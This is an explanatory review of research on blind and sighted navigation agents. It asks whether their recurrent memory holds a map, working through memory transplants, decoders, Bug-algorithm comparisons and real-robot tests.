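At every step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and its heading, all relative to where it started. It also receives the action it has just taken and a signal that shows when the goal is near. The signal stays at 0.5 until the agent is within half a metre of the goal, then gives the remaining distance in metres. The researchers added the signal because agents did not learn to stop reliably without it, so the success rate depends partly on it.

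The position sensor is noiseless and already adds up the agent's movements. Every step or turn moves the agent exactly as intended unless something is in the way.

The network is a three-layer LSTM. Each layer carries two lists of 512 numbers from one step to the next, which makes 3,072 memory units in total. No unit has a fixed link to any place in the building.

The agent trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings. It received a reward of 2.5 for stopping at the goal and 1 for each metre of progress towards it, minus 0.001 per step. Walking away from the goal and back adds no net progress reward, so before discounting, a detour loses only the 0.001 per step. But training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the final 2.5 to about 0.9. Training therefore favoured short routes.

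### Results in unfamiliar buildings

Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent in 1,008 episodes in 18 Matterport3D buildings that it had not trained in. The shortest route to the goal was between 1.2 and 30 m long in each episode, and at least 1.1 times the straight-line distance, so the agent could not walk straight there. It had up to 2,000 actions per episode, four times the usual limit.

They compared the agent without a camera with a depth-camera agent from *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, in which Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021) tested several sighted agents in Matterport3D. All of these sighted agents also had the position sensor. The table includes two more of the sighted agents and a simple wall-following rule called a Bug algorithm. The last column is SPL divided by the success rate.

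| Agent | Success rate | SPL | Efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 95.1% | 0.629 | 0.66 |
| Depth camera, trained on HM3D | 94.0% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Depth camera, trained on Matterport3D | 89% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Colour camera, trained on HM3D | 85% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Bug algorithm with the better turn supplied | 100% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The blind agent reaches its goal about as often as the best agent with a depth sensor, but it travels roughly 15 m for every 10 m needed.

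The success rates don't fairly measure what a camera adds. The blind agent's training set included 72 Matterport3D buildings, while the best depth agent trained only on HM3D. The blind agent also trained for about 2 billion steps, compared with 1.5 billion for the depth agent. If the sighted agents were limited to the usual 500 actions, the blind agent also had more time to recover from dead ends. The gap in efficiency is better evidence, because both depth agents in the table took far more direct routes than the blind agent, even though they trained on different buildings.

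### Comparison with a Bug algorithm

Bug algorithms are simple rules for reaching known coordinates among unknown obstacles. *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles* (Lumelsky and Stepanov, 1987) considers a robot that knows its own coordinates and the target's and can feel when it touches something. The robot heads straight for the target. When it hits an obstacle, it follows the edge until it reaches a suitable place to leave and then heads for the target again.

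*A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) describes how Bug1 and Bug2 choose where to leave an obstacle. Bug1 goes all the way round the obstacle, then returns to the point on its edge closest to the target and leaves from there. Bug2 leaves when it meets the straight line from start to target again, if it is closer to the target than where it hit the obstacle.

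When the robot hits a wall, it cannot tell whether left or right is the shorter way round. The survey by McGuire and colleagues includes several rules for choosing, and each does well in some layouts and badly in others. Wijmans and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their Bug algorithm the better direction. It then reached every goal, but its SPL of 0.46 corresponds to travelling roughly 22 m when the shortest path is 10 m.

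The blind agent therefore finds shorter routes than this rule, even though it isn't told the better direction. Other simple rules might score above 0.46, because the Bug algorithm in the comparison follows a wall until it reaches the other side, while some versions in the survey leave an obstacle as soon as the way to the target is clear.

No robot with these senses can guarantee short routes everywhere. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that, for any method of choosing a path, someone can design a set of obstacles that forces a path of length

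$$P \ge D + \sum_i p_i - \delta$$

where $D$ is the straight-line distance from start to target, $p_i$ are the perimeters of the obstacles within that distance of the target, and $\delta$ is as small as one likes. The proof starts the robot in a long dead-end corridor that opens away from the target. It then deletes every stretch of wall that the robot never touched, so that only obstacles the robot ran into remain.

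The proof assumes nothing about how the robot makes its decisions, so it should apply to a neural network too. If so, the blind agent's advantage over the Bug algorithm must depend on the kind of building. Homes share features such as straight walls and rooms with doorways, and an agent trained in 483 scans can learn which way around an obstacle usually works.

The Bug algorithms and the blind agent both depend on accurate position readings. When McGuire and colleagues added various kinds of sensor noise in simulation, drifting odometry had the most noticeable effect on the Bug algorithms. Wijmans and colleagues did not test their agent with noisy movements, so its 95.1% success rate applies only to a robot whose position readings are always exact.

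### Why the agent follows walls

The blind agent spends most of an episode close to a wall, even though it gets more reward for arriving sooner and straighter paths through open space would usually be quicker. Wijmans and colleagues propose that it does this because it is both unfamiliar with the building and able to find obstacles only by bumping into them.

The second condition holds even in the buildings the agent trained in. Each episode sets the origin at the agent's starting position and north as the direction it first faces. "5 m north" is therefore a different spot in every episode, and an agent without a camera has no direct way to recognise which building it is in.

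To test this explanation, the researchers trained the same network in a single building, with coordinates that always referred to the same spots, and repeated this in three buildings. The agents learned nearly perfect routes, with an average SPL of 0.99 during training, and did not follow walls. They failed every time in a new building.

With fixed coordinates, a network can learn the best action for each combination of position and goal, much as someone who knows a house well can cross it in the dark. In another building, the same action might lead into a wall. The experiment shows that blindness alone doesn't produce wall-following, but it changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, so it doesn't show which change mattered. Training an agent in one building, with coordinates that restart in every episode, would help to separate the two effects. That agent might learn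 to recognise its location from the pattern of its collisions and then take shorter routes.

Following walls helps a blind agent because walls lead to doorways. But an agent that only follows walls will circle a kitchen island forever if it starts following the island's edge. It could use its position reading to notice that it has returned to the same spot, but only if it remembers having been there.

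### Detecting a collision from the position reading

The robot of Lumelsky and Stepanov has a touch sensor. The blind agent does not, so it has to infer contact from its own movement. Suppose it faces north, its position reads 3 m north, and it steps forward. If the way is clear, the next reading is 3.25 m. If the reading is 3.05 m, something stopped the agent after 5 cm. To detect this, the network has to combine the last action with the change in position:

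$$\text{forward action and } \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert < 0.25 \text{ m} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{collision}$$

where $p_t$ is the position reading at step $t$. The sensor reports only the current position, so the network must have kept the previous one, or something equivalent, in its memory.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. They used a million examples from the agent's episodes in the training buildings. When tested in other buildings, the decoder was right 98% of the time.

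The paper compares this with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, but always answering "no collision" would score higher if collisions are rare.

The result is more convincing because the decoder is linear. A clear step north raises the north coordinate by 0.25 m, a clear step south lowers it by 0.25 m, and a fully blocked step leaves it unchanged. A linear decoder only weights its inputs and adds them up, so it cannot separate the blocked step's middle value from the values on both sides. If it can decode collisions from the memory, the network has probably already compared the agent's positions before and after the step. An untrained LSTM might do part of this by accident, so running the same decoder on one would show how much of the 98% came from training.

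The researchers then retrained the decoder with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. These units, about 0.3% of the memory, still gave 96% accuracy. When their activity was plotted in two dimensions, the time steps fell into four groups: collisions, clear steps forward, and two groups of turns. The separation between turns and steps is expected because the agent receives its last action as an input, but the network had to compute whether a step was blocked or clear.

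Wijmans and colleagues call these units collision-detection neurons but did not disable them. The agent must detect contact somehow to follow walls as it does, but it may use other units, because a decoder that needs only ten units will leave out any that duplicate them. A direct test would fix the ten units at their average values and count how often the agent keeps pushing against a wall.

### Why collisions were hard to read in other agents

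Dwivedi and colleagues could decode collisions only poorly, or not at all, from their trained agents. Several differences between the two studies could explain this.

A lack of collisions in the recordings is an unlikely cause. Dwivedi and colleagues encouraged the person who created the paths to explore each room fully, return to earlier spots and bump into things on purpose. The training episodes averaged 480 steps and provided about 28,000 examples, which is far fewer than a million but should still have been enough to detect a clear signal.

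How the paths were chosen may matter more. The blind agent chose its own actions and received a record of each one, while the networks in the earlier study followed human paths without such a record.

Differences in scoring could also exaggerate the contrast. Dwivedi and colleagues mainly report correlations, while Wijmans and colleagues report accuracy. If collisions are rare, a decoder that never predicts one has high accuracy but no correlation with actual collisions.

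The best-supported explanation is that collisions are less useful to an agent with a camera. When Dwivedi and colleagues blanked the images and left only the position input, decoders predicted collisions slightly better from the untrained point-goal networks than from the trained ones. The position input therefore contained information about collisions, and training seems to have made it harder to decode. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that this information may not be relevant to the task.

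The two studies also differ in network design, memory size and buildings, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could train two agents that differ only in whether they have a camera, let both choose their own actions, and apply the same decoder to each. If the difference arises because collision information is more useful to a blind agent, the decoder should detect collisions easily in the blind agent but struggle to in the sighted one.

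### How far back the agent's memory reaches

Detecting a collision requires information from only the last step or two. To test whether the agent uses older information, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the most recent $k$ observations. At every step, they reset the memory to zeros, fed those observations through the network in order, and let the agent act on the result.

With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached the goal. It still had the goal's location, but it could not compare its current position with the previous one. Once it was pressed against a wall, each further attempt to step forward left the network's input unchanged, so its preferences among actions stayed the same too. The agent therefore needs some memory, though this failure doesn't show that the memory must be long.

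The stronger evidence is that performance kept improving as $k$ grew and levelled off only at about 1,000 steps. The agent covers 89 m on average in that many steps. It would have covered 250 m if every action had been an unblocked step forward, so nearly two-thirds of its actions must have been turns or blocked steps.

The 1,000-step figure probably reflects the length of the episodes as much as the network. The longest test routes were 30 m. At its usual efficiency, the agent would walk about 45 m to complete one, or roughly 500 steps at the same pace. Most successful episodes would then end well before step 1,000, so limiting the memory to 1,000 steps would remove nothing from them. The result suggests that the agent does best with nearly its whole history, but doesn't show how much longer the memory could last in a larger building.

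Shortening the agent's memory also puts it in situations it never met in training. Wijmans and colleagues note that the agent might have acted differently if it had really started where its shortened memory begins. The position readings are unfamiliar too, because every training episode began with a reading of zero, while a shortened memory may begin with 7 m north. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information.

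The researchers addressed this by training new agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These agents did better than the original agent did under the same limit, so unfamiliarity had caused part of the drop. But the new agents also generally did better with longer memories, and even those with a limit of 256 steps, or about 23 m of travel, did not match the agent with unlimited memory.

The researchers could not train with longer limits because the computation grows in proportion to the limit, so a limit of 128 steps takes 128 times as much as a limit of one. Performance did not rise steadily with the limit. The researchers suspect that longer limits also make training less effective, because each update draws on many more observations. If so, the agent with 256 steps may have fallen short partly because it trained less well, and how much memory the task requires remains uncertain.

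A later experiment with a robot arm shows how a short memory can trap a robot that works by touch. In *ProDapt*, Pizarro Bejarano, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to move the tip of an arm to a goal past obstacles that it could not see. Some controllers received only the most recent observations, up to 50. One obstacle was a slanted wall that led the arm towards a second, longer wall. Each of these controllers failed to get past this obstacle in all 35 simulated attempts. By the time the arm had felt its way along the long wall, the controller's recent observations no longer included the other end of the obstacle, and the arm repeated the same loop.

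A controller that also stored the last ten points of contact succeeded in 80% of attempts. Each point took four numbers, two for its position and two for the direction of the contact, so 40 numbers were enough to break the loop. The blind agent's need for a long memory therefore doesn't show that it stores a map, since shortening the memory would also harm an agent that kept only a few contact points. To find out what the memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted it into a second agent and tried to decode floor plans from it.

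## Whether the agent's memory contains a map

A blind agent usually bumps into walls, follows them and backs out of dead ends before it reaches its goal. If its memory keeps the layout it encountered, another agent that starts with that memory should be able to make the same trip by a shorter route. Wijmans and colleagues built their main experiment on this idea and modelled it on a 1973 study by Emil Menzel, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free to collect the food, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing the person's steps.

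### Transplanting the memory

The first agent walks from its start to its goal. The researchers then copy its final hidden state into a second blind agent with the same sensors and network design. The second agent either repeats the trip or walks back from the goal to the start. Both agents use the same coordinates, so "3 m north" is the same spot for each.

The second agent trains separately, with the same reward and in the same buildings as the first, but it starts every episode with a memory transplanted from the first agent. It can therefore learn to use these memories while the first agent's network stays unchanged. The test buildings are new to both agents, so anything the second agent knows about a building at the start must come from the first agent's trip.

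On the repeated trip, the second agent's SPL was 0.850, compared with 0.629 for the first agent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with about 0.84 for the best agents with cameras and conclude that a blind agent's memories are "as valuable as having vision". But the agents with cameras are new to the building, while the second agent has the benefit of a complete earlier trip.

The gain of 0.22 over the first agent also overstates the memory's contribution. Second agents that started with an all-zero memory already had an SPL of about 0.72, although they had no more information about the building than the first agent had at the start. One reason they scored higher than the first agent is that the researchers dropped the 50 of 1,008 episodes in which the first agent failed, because those left no completed trip to repeat. Dropping the same episodes from the first agent's results would raise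 its SPL to about 0.66.

The starting direction may account for some of the remaining 0.06. A second agent starts out facing the way the first agent faced when it arrived. On the return trip this is a strong clue, because the agent can turn round and walk back the way the first one came. On the repeated trip it doesn't show which way to set off, but it may hint at which side the goal can be approached from. Differences between training runs could also contribute.

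The fair comparison is therefore between SPL scores of 0.850 and about 0.72. Both come from second agents with the same episodes, starting directions, network design and training, but different starting memories. The transplanted memory raised SPL by about 0.13 and the success rate by about 4 percentage points. If the extra successes had an efficiency of around 0.8, they would add about 0.03 to SPL, and shorter routes would account for the remaining 0.10 or so.

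As a further control, the researchers moved an untrained network along the trained agent's path and used its memory. This memory helped no more than an empty one, even though the untrained network had received the same position readings in the same order, so navigation training must have made the trained agent's memory useful. But an untrained LSTM may lose old readings quickly, so the control is weak evidence about the form in which the trained network keeps them.

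The transplanted memory was equally useful in both directions, within the margin of error. This is evidence against the memory being a plain list of actions, which would be awkward to use backwards, but it could still be a list of places along the route, which an agent can follow either way. The robot arm of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues escaped its loops with only ten stored contact points, and a similar list could help a blind agent on a second trip without being a floor plan.

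The transplant also does not show how the first agent uses its own memory. The second agent trained on such memories for a long time, like a decoder that produces movements instead of predictions. Its success shows that a network can learn to navigate using the information in them. Sending the first agent on the trip again, with its final memory intact and no further training, could test whether it already uses its memory this way.

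### Shortcuts

To find out where the second agent saves distance, Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in the first agent's paths from 216 test episodes. They defined a detour as any stretch that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the episodes had at least one, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m.

They then measured how far apart the two agents' paths were. For each point on path $A$, they found the distance to the nearest point on path $B$ and averaged the results:

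$$D(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\min_{b \in B}\, d(a,b)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of points on path $A$ and $d$ is walkable distance. The order of the paths matters. If the first agent made a detour that the second agent skipped, points on the detour lie far from the second path, but every point on the second path may still lie on the first. The difference between the two averages therefore measures how much of the first agent's wandering the second agent cut out:

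$$\text{detour removal} = D(\text{first} \to \text{second}) - D(\text{second} \to \text{first})$$

Suppose the first agent walks 20 m, including a side trip of 4 m out and 4 m back, and the second agent follows the same route without the side trip. The side trip makes up 40% of the first path and is on average 2 m from the second path, so the detour removal is 0.4 × 2 m = 0.8 m.

| Second agent's starting memory | SPL, repeated trip | Detour removal, repeated trip | Detour removal, return trip |
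|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| From an untrained network | about 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 0.850 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

An agent with an empty memory also skips some of the detours, since it doesn't know about them and may turn the other way by chance. The trained agent's memory more than doubles the effect.

Crossing ground that the first agent never walked on would be better evidence of a map than skipping a detour, which only requires knowing which parts of the old route to leave out. Wijmans and colleagues looked for this in the episodes where the first agent's SPL was below its average. Points on the second agent's path were on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the repeated trip, and 0.55 m on the return trip. They take this to mean that the memory includes guesses about unexplored space, which let the second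 agent cut across a room where the first had followed two of its walls.

An average of 0.32 m is not much more than one step of 0.25 m. It could come from a few large shortcuts among many retraced routes, or from an agent that keeps slightly farther from the wall all the way. The researchers give this distance only for second agents that start with the trained agent's memory. A second agent with an empty memory would also leave the old path, since it has no record of that path and would start by walking towards the goal. Without the same measurement for that agent, we can't attribute the 0.32 m to the memory. And if the second agent correctly expects the middle of a room to be clear, it could have learned that from the rooms it trained in.

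### Navigating from memory alone

In a harder version of the transplant, Wijmans and colleagues removed the second agent's position sensor, leaving it with only the transplanted memory and a record of its last action. Every action moves the agent by an exact amount, so in principle it could work out its position by counting steps and turns. Collisions make this difficult, because an agent without position readings can't tell a blocked step from a clear one.

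The second agent trained under these conditions, including the missing sensor. The researchers also had to change the reward to help it learn, partly by adding a bonus for turning towards the shortest path. It often completed trips of up to about 5 m and did worse on longer ones. The return trip was easier, because the agent could make progress just by turning round and walking forward.

The test shows that the memory alone can guide trips of 5 m or less, but this need not take much information. The first agent received the goal's coordinates at every step, so its memory probably holds the direction and distance from start to goal. On a short route with one or two corners, that and a rough idea of which side is open may be enough. The results for longer trips are better evidence of whether the memory contains a map. An agent with a detailed and accurate map should be able to plan around several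 obstacles, although its errors in counting steps would still build up.

### Decoding a floor plan

The researchers also tried to read a map out of the memory directly. They trained a decoder to turn the first agent's final hidden state into an occupancy map of 96 by 96 cells, each marked free or blocked. It had to predict only cells within 2.5 m of somewhere the agent had been. They trained it on episodes from the training buildings and tested it on 5,000 episodes in new buildings.

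They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), which measures how far two regions overlap. For free space, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{cells that are free in both maps}}{\text{cells that are free in at least one map}}$$

If the true map has 100 free cells and the decoder marks 100 cells as free, but only 50 of them are right, the maps share 50 of the 150 cells that are free in at least one map, so the IoU is 33%.

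The average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's memory. If the decoder marks about as many cells free as there really are, it correctly identifies roughly 49% of the free cells with the trained memory and 22% with the untrained one. General knowledge of buildings can't explain the difference, because the decoder could learn that equally well in both cases, so the trained memory must contain information about the particular building.

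General knowledge still supplies part of the map. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor, though the agent might never have touched that second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs such knowledge to fill in places the agent has not visited, and describe the memory as necessary but not sufficient. The decoder is large enough to store this knowledge, with nearly four million weights in its first two layers.

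The memory might therefore hold only the agent's path and the places where it was blocked, and the decoder might turn these into rooms and corridors. A blind agent's path is especially informative because the agent follows walls, tracing the outlines of the rooms. Researchers could train the same kind of decoder on a plain list of the agent's positions and collisions. If it drew equally good maps, there would be no reason to think the network had worked out the floor plan itself.

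IoU also depends on how much of the area is free. In a building where 40% of the cells are free, a decoder that marked every cell as free would score 40% without any memory. The untrained network's 12.5% is a useful comparison, but the score of such a fixed answer would be a better baseline for judging the map's 32.5% overlap.

### Past positions and forgotten detours

If the memory holds mainly a path, a decoder should be able to recover where the agent has been. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict the agent's position up to 256 steps earlier. The average error for its position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when the decoder received the memory from a different episode.

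Some of that accuracy may come from the agent's current position. An agent that is now 8 m east of its start was probably farther west 100 steps ago, and a decoder can guess this without any record of the route. The true memory contains the current position, while a memory from another episode contains the wrong one, so the true memory could give better estimates even if it stored nothing about the past. A decoder given only the current sensor reading would show how much of the 1.0 m accuracy depends on memory of the past.

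Positions on detours were harder to decode than positions on the rest of the route. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets its detours and remembers what matters for reaching the goal. This would be a sensible use of limited memory and would help explain why a second agent with the same memory skips the detours.

But detours would be hard to decode even if the agent's memory stored every step in the same way. When the memory holds little information about where the agent was, the decoder's output will tend to be a point on a plausible route from the start to the present position, and a detour lies off that route. If the agent instead discards a detour after finishing it, decoding should be accurate for the detour at first, then get worse faster than for an ordinary stretch of the same age.

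The agent needs to remember something about a dead end, or it might walk back in. Its performance also improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. It may remember that a way is closed but forget the path it took to find that out.

If the memory does leave out detours, the transplant is weaker evidence for a map. A second agent with a full map would have to work out which parts of the old route to skip. If the first agent's memory already holds the route without its detours, the second agent only has to follow it. Both accounts predict a higher SPL, more detour removal and equal success in both directions. They differ when the second agent has to reach a third place, such as a room the first agent passed on the way. A map would help it get there by a short route, while a stored route would help only if the place lay on it.

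The decoders also predicted the agent's position 10 steps ahead better than chance. This doesn't require the agent to have a plan, because an agent that is following a wall will usually still be following it 10 steps later. For predictions further ahead, the decoders' absolute error was about the same as chance, and their errors were largest when the agent was about to turn back. This is expected, since an agent that knew it would have to turn back would presumably not have gone that way.

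### The agent with a depth camera

An agent with a camera gathers far more information about a building than a blind one, so we might expect its memory to contain a better map. Wijmans and colleagues tested this with an agent from *DD-PPO* that had a depth camera. They used only the map decoder. A memory transplant would have revealed little, because the agent's routes are already so short that a second agent could hardly improve on them.

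The two scores they calculated disagree:

| Memory of the depth-camera network | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of free cells and the percentage of blocked cells that the decoder gets right. A decoder that gives the same answer for every cell scores 50%.

IoU and balanced accuracy can rank two decoders in opposite orders. Suppose 40 of 100 cells are free. A decoder that marks all 100 as free has an IoU of 40% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Another decoder correctly identifies 25 of the 40 free cells and 37 of the 60 blocked ones. It has learned something about the layout, and its balanced accuracy is 62%, but its IoU is slightly lower, at 39.7%. The untrained network's scores look much like those of a decoder that marks nearly every cell as free. If its decoder did that,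 balanced accuracy is the better guide, and the trained memory does contain some information about the layout, though not much.

Wijmans and colleagues say that the results are not convincing either way. The depth-camera agent's scores also can't be compared with the blind agent's, because the two were trained and tested in different sets of buildings. IoU depends so much on the buildings and the set-up that even the untrained network's 42.9% is higher than the blind agent's 32.5%. The researchers report only IoU for the blind agent, so it isn't known whether its advantage over an untrained network would hold under balanced accuracy.

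Wijmans and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that networks learn a demanding strategy such as mapping only when easier ones don't work. An agent with a depth camera can see the gap between the sofa and the wall and walk through it, so it has less need than a blind agent to remember where the gap was. This fits Dwivedi and colleagues' finding that collisions were hard to decode from the networks of agents that could see obstacles ahead. Wijmans and colleagues also suggest that an agent with a camera may keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect to which, and fill in the details by looking.

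Other differences between the agents could produce the same result. The blind agent follows walls, so much of the floor plan can be inferred from its path alone. The depth-camera agent cuts across open floor, so its path contains less information about where the walls are. Moving the depth-camera network along a blind agent's paths would remove this difference.

The agents also receive different position inputs. The blind agent receives its position in coordinates that stay fixed for the whole episode, and the decoder's map also uses fixed coordinates. The network in *DD-PPO* receives the goal's current position relative to the agent, which changes whenever the agent turns. To build a fixed map, it would have to convert each view and position reading into common coordinates. Its memory may hold a lot of information about the building in a form that this decoder can't convert into a map.

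An agent with a camera can still form a readable record of its surroundings. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025) describes a real robot whose memory holds elements of the scene's structure.

### Lining up successive views

Recurrent networks may also be bad at combining views from different positions, however useful a map would be, as Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*. They read the blind-agent study as evidence that spatial information can be decoded when the agent senses obstacles only by contact, and say that the effect does not extend to images.

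One experiment tested the idea without a navigation task. A simulated robot moved at random. At each step, the network received an exact description of the robot's movement and the labels of some landmarks, with their coordinates relative to the robot's position and heading. At the end, the network had to recall the labels in order and give every landmark's position relative to the robot's final position. Standard recurrent networks, including the LSTM and the GRU, recalled all the labels correctly but made large errors in the positions, especially for landmarks from the earliest steps.

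The task is hard because every movement changes the coordinates of everything the robot remembers. If a landmark is $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the left, and the robot turns left by an angle $\theta$, the new coordinates are

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

A landmark 2 m straight ahead is 2 m to the right after a 90° left turn. To make this update, the network has to multiply the landmark's stored coordinates ($x$ and $y$) by the cosine and sine of the turn angle ($\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$). An ordinary LSTM forms new memory content mainly by adding weighted versions of the input and the old hidden state. Its gates multiply too, but only to scale each unit by a factor between 0 and 1.

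Yang and colleagues added a direct multiplication. In their spatially enhanced recurrent unit (SRU), the new content is

$$g_t = \tanh\big(s_t \odot (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\big), \qquad s_t = W_s x_t + b_s$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Without $s_t$, this is the standard LSTM formula. The change greatly reduced the position errors and left the recall of labels intact.

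The researchers then trained simulated robots with a forward-facing depth camera to reach a goal position, using the same design and training except for the memory. They tested the best network of each type in 120 new environments:

| Environment | Success with LSTM | Success with spatially enhanced LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 70.3% | 75.9% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| Stairs | 33.1% | 79.3% |
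| Pits | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Overall | 63.5% | 76.5% |

About nine-tenths of the overall gain comes from the stairs, where the robot has to deal with height and steps that hide one another. In mazes, where remembering dead ends should help most, the gain is under 6 points. Still, some individual runs failed in ways that would be expected from poor spatial memory. One robot with an ordinary LSTM went back and forth in a dead-end corridor, and another, while turning, failed to avoid a pit it had already passed and could no longer see.

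These results make it plausible that the depth-camera agent's LSTM had trouble assembling a map, and they help explain why the blind agent's LSTM might not have. The blind agent's position readings are already in fixed coordinates, and every collision happens where it is standing, so it has no views to line up. But the landmark test shows only what these networks learned in one course of training, not that an LSTM is incapable of the task.

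Retraining the depth-camera agent with spatially enhanced units would help decide between the two explanations. If its old memory was the obstacle, a map should become easier to decode. If the agent has no use for a map because it can see, better memory should make little difference.

### What "map" means here

Whether the blind agent has a map depends partly on how "map" is defined. Wijmans and colleagues use the word for any representation of space that supports intelligent navigation, such as taking shortcuts. The transplant result is good evidence of a map in this sense, because something in the blind agent's memory lets a second agent take a shorter route. Wijmans said of the agent's training that "the result was mapping" (Georgia Tech, 2023).

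Many biologists define a map more strictly. *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), by John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, set out the idea that the brain contains a cognitive map. As Wijmans and colleagues summarise it, an animal with such a map can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where that point is, so it has to work out its own location on the map. The term also implies a particular mechanism in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, where some cells are active only when the animal is in a certain place.

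The blind agent doesn't meet this definition, and Wijmans and colleagues don't claim that it does. A sensor gives it its position at every step, so it never has to work out where it is on a map. The test without a position sensor comes closer, but the second agent always began that test at one end of a trip recorded in its memory. Wijmans and colleagues also make no claim about how the network stores spatial information, and they leave open whether it contains anything like the brain's place-related cells.

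Animal research also shows that a short route alone is weak evidence of a map. Desert ants wander in search of food and then return to the nest almost in a straight line, yet biologists disagree about whether insects form maps at all. Path integration is enough to explain the ants' straight return, and the second agent's position sensor gives it the same information that path integration would. But path integration can't explain why the second agent does better than second agents with an empty memory, which have the same sensor. That advantage requires some record of obstacles or of the route around them.

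### What a causal account would add

Researchers still disagree about whether navigation agents' hidden states contain the layout of a space or only associations between situations and responses, according to *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025). Decoding a layout from the hidden states can't settle this, because the decoder may have constructed it. It would be more convincing to identify the units that represent a wall, for example, explain how a collision changes them, and show that altering them changes the agent's route.

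In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network's hidden state consists of many grids, each laid out like the board. In some of these grids, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will later move in a certain direction, such as right. Researchers can therefore read a box's planned route off the grids without training a decoder.

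Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these grids. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% when they erased what 59 of the grids had carried over from the previous step, and by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. Because the network could still recompute values from the current image, this test removed stored plans with less risk of giving the network unusual inputs. In a separate test, they edited the grids for box and agent movements to indicate a different move, and the network made that move 88.1% of the time.

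The researchers also traced how the plan forms. Some of the network's weights extend a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Negative values at walls stop the route and can travel back along it, erasing the last few moves and letting another route take over. When they strengthened these weights by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one.

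Nothing comparable exists for the blind agent, and its design makes the work harder. The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input and has a place in its memory for every square. The blind agent's LSTM has no such layout, so a wall might correspond to a pattern across hundreds of units that also changes as the agent moves. Researchers could still use the map decoder to search for a small change to the hidden state that makes the decoder draw a wall across a clear route. They could then apply that change while the agent is walking and see whether the agent takes a detour.

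## A real robot that predicts its motion and corrects it with its sensors

Most of the agents described so far moved only in simulation, where each action takes effect at once and moves the agent by a fixed amount. A real robot takes time to speed up and brake, and its sensors can give conflicting estimates of its position. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), by Steeven Janny and colleagues at NAVER LABS Europe, examines how a trained network handles these problems. They trained point-goal agents in simulation and then recorded 262 episodes on a physical robot.

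### What the robot senses and how it moves

At every decision, the network receives:

- a colour image from a camera on the robot
- a range scan, which is a list of distances to the nearest obstacles in different directions, calculated from depth cameras
- the robot's position according to wheel odometry
- a second position estimate, from a localisation system that uses a laser scanner
- its own previous action

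The two position estimates replace the simulated agents' perfect sensor. The odometry estimate changes smoothly but drifts. The localisation system matches laser readings to a map of the building, so its errors don't accumulate, but a bad match can make its estimate jump. The network receives only the resulting position, not the map.

*Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (Park, Racca and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same agent and describes its design. The goal's coordinates stay fixed relative to the starting point, so the network has to work out the remaining distance. The agent's actions are speeds rather than steps, chosen from 28 combinations of four forward speeds and seven turning speeds. A GRU holds its memory.

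The robot doesn't reach a commanded speed immediately. A standard equation for this kind of delayed response is

$$\frac{d^2v}{dt^2} = \omega^2(u - v) - 2\zeta\omega\frac{dv}{dt}$$

where $u$ is the commanded speed and $v$ the actual one. A larger $\omega$ means a faster response. The damping $\zeta$ determines whether the speed settles smoothly or overshoots and swings back. If a robot moving at 1 m/s brakes evenly over half a second, it travels another 25 cm after the command to stop. An agent that trained with instant stops would not allow for those 25 cm and could hit a door frame.

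*Learning to Navigate Efficiently and Precisely in Real Environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) had already added realistic robot motion to the training simulator. Janny and colleagues' agent, trained with realistic motion, succeeded in 92.5% of episodes on the real robot, averaged over four runs of 20 episodes each. Two agents trained without it succeeded in 10% and 0%. NAVER LABS Europe's *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI* concludes that "physics clearly matters" and reports near-perfect scores for its agents in several buildings in France and Korea.

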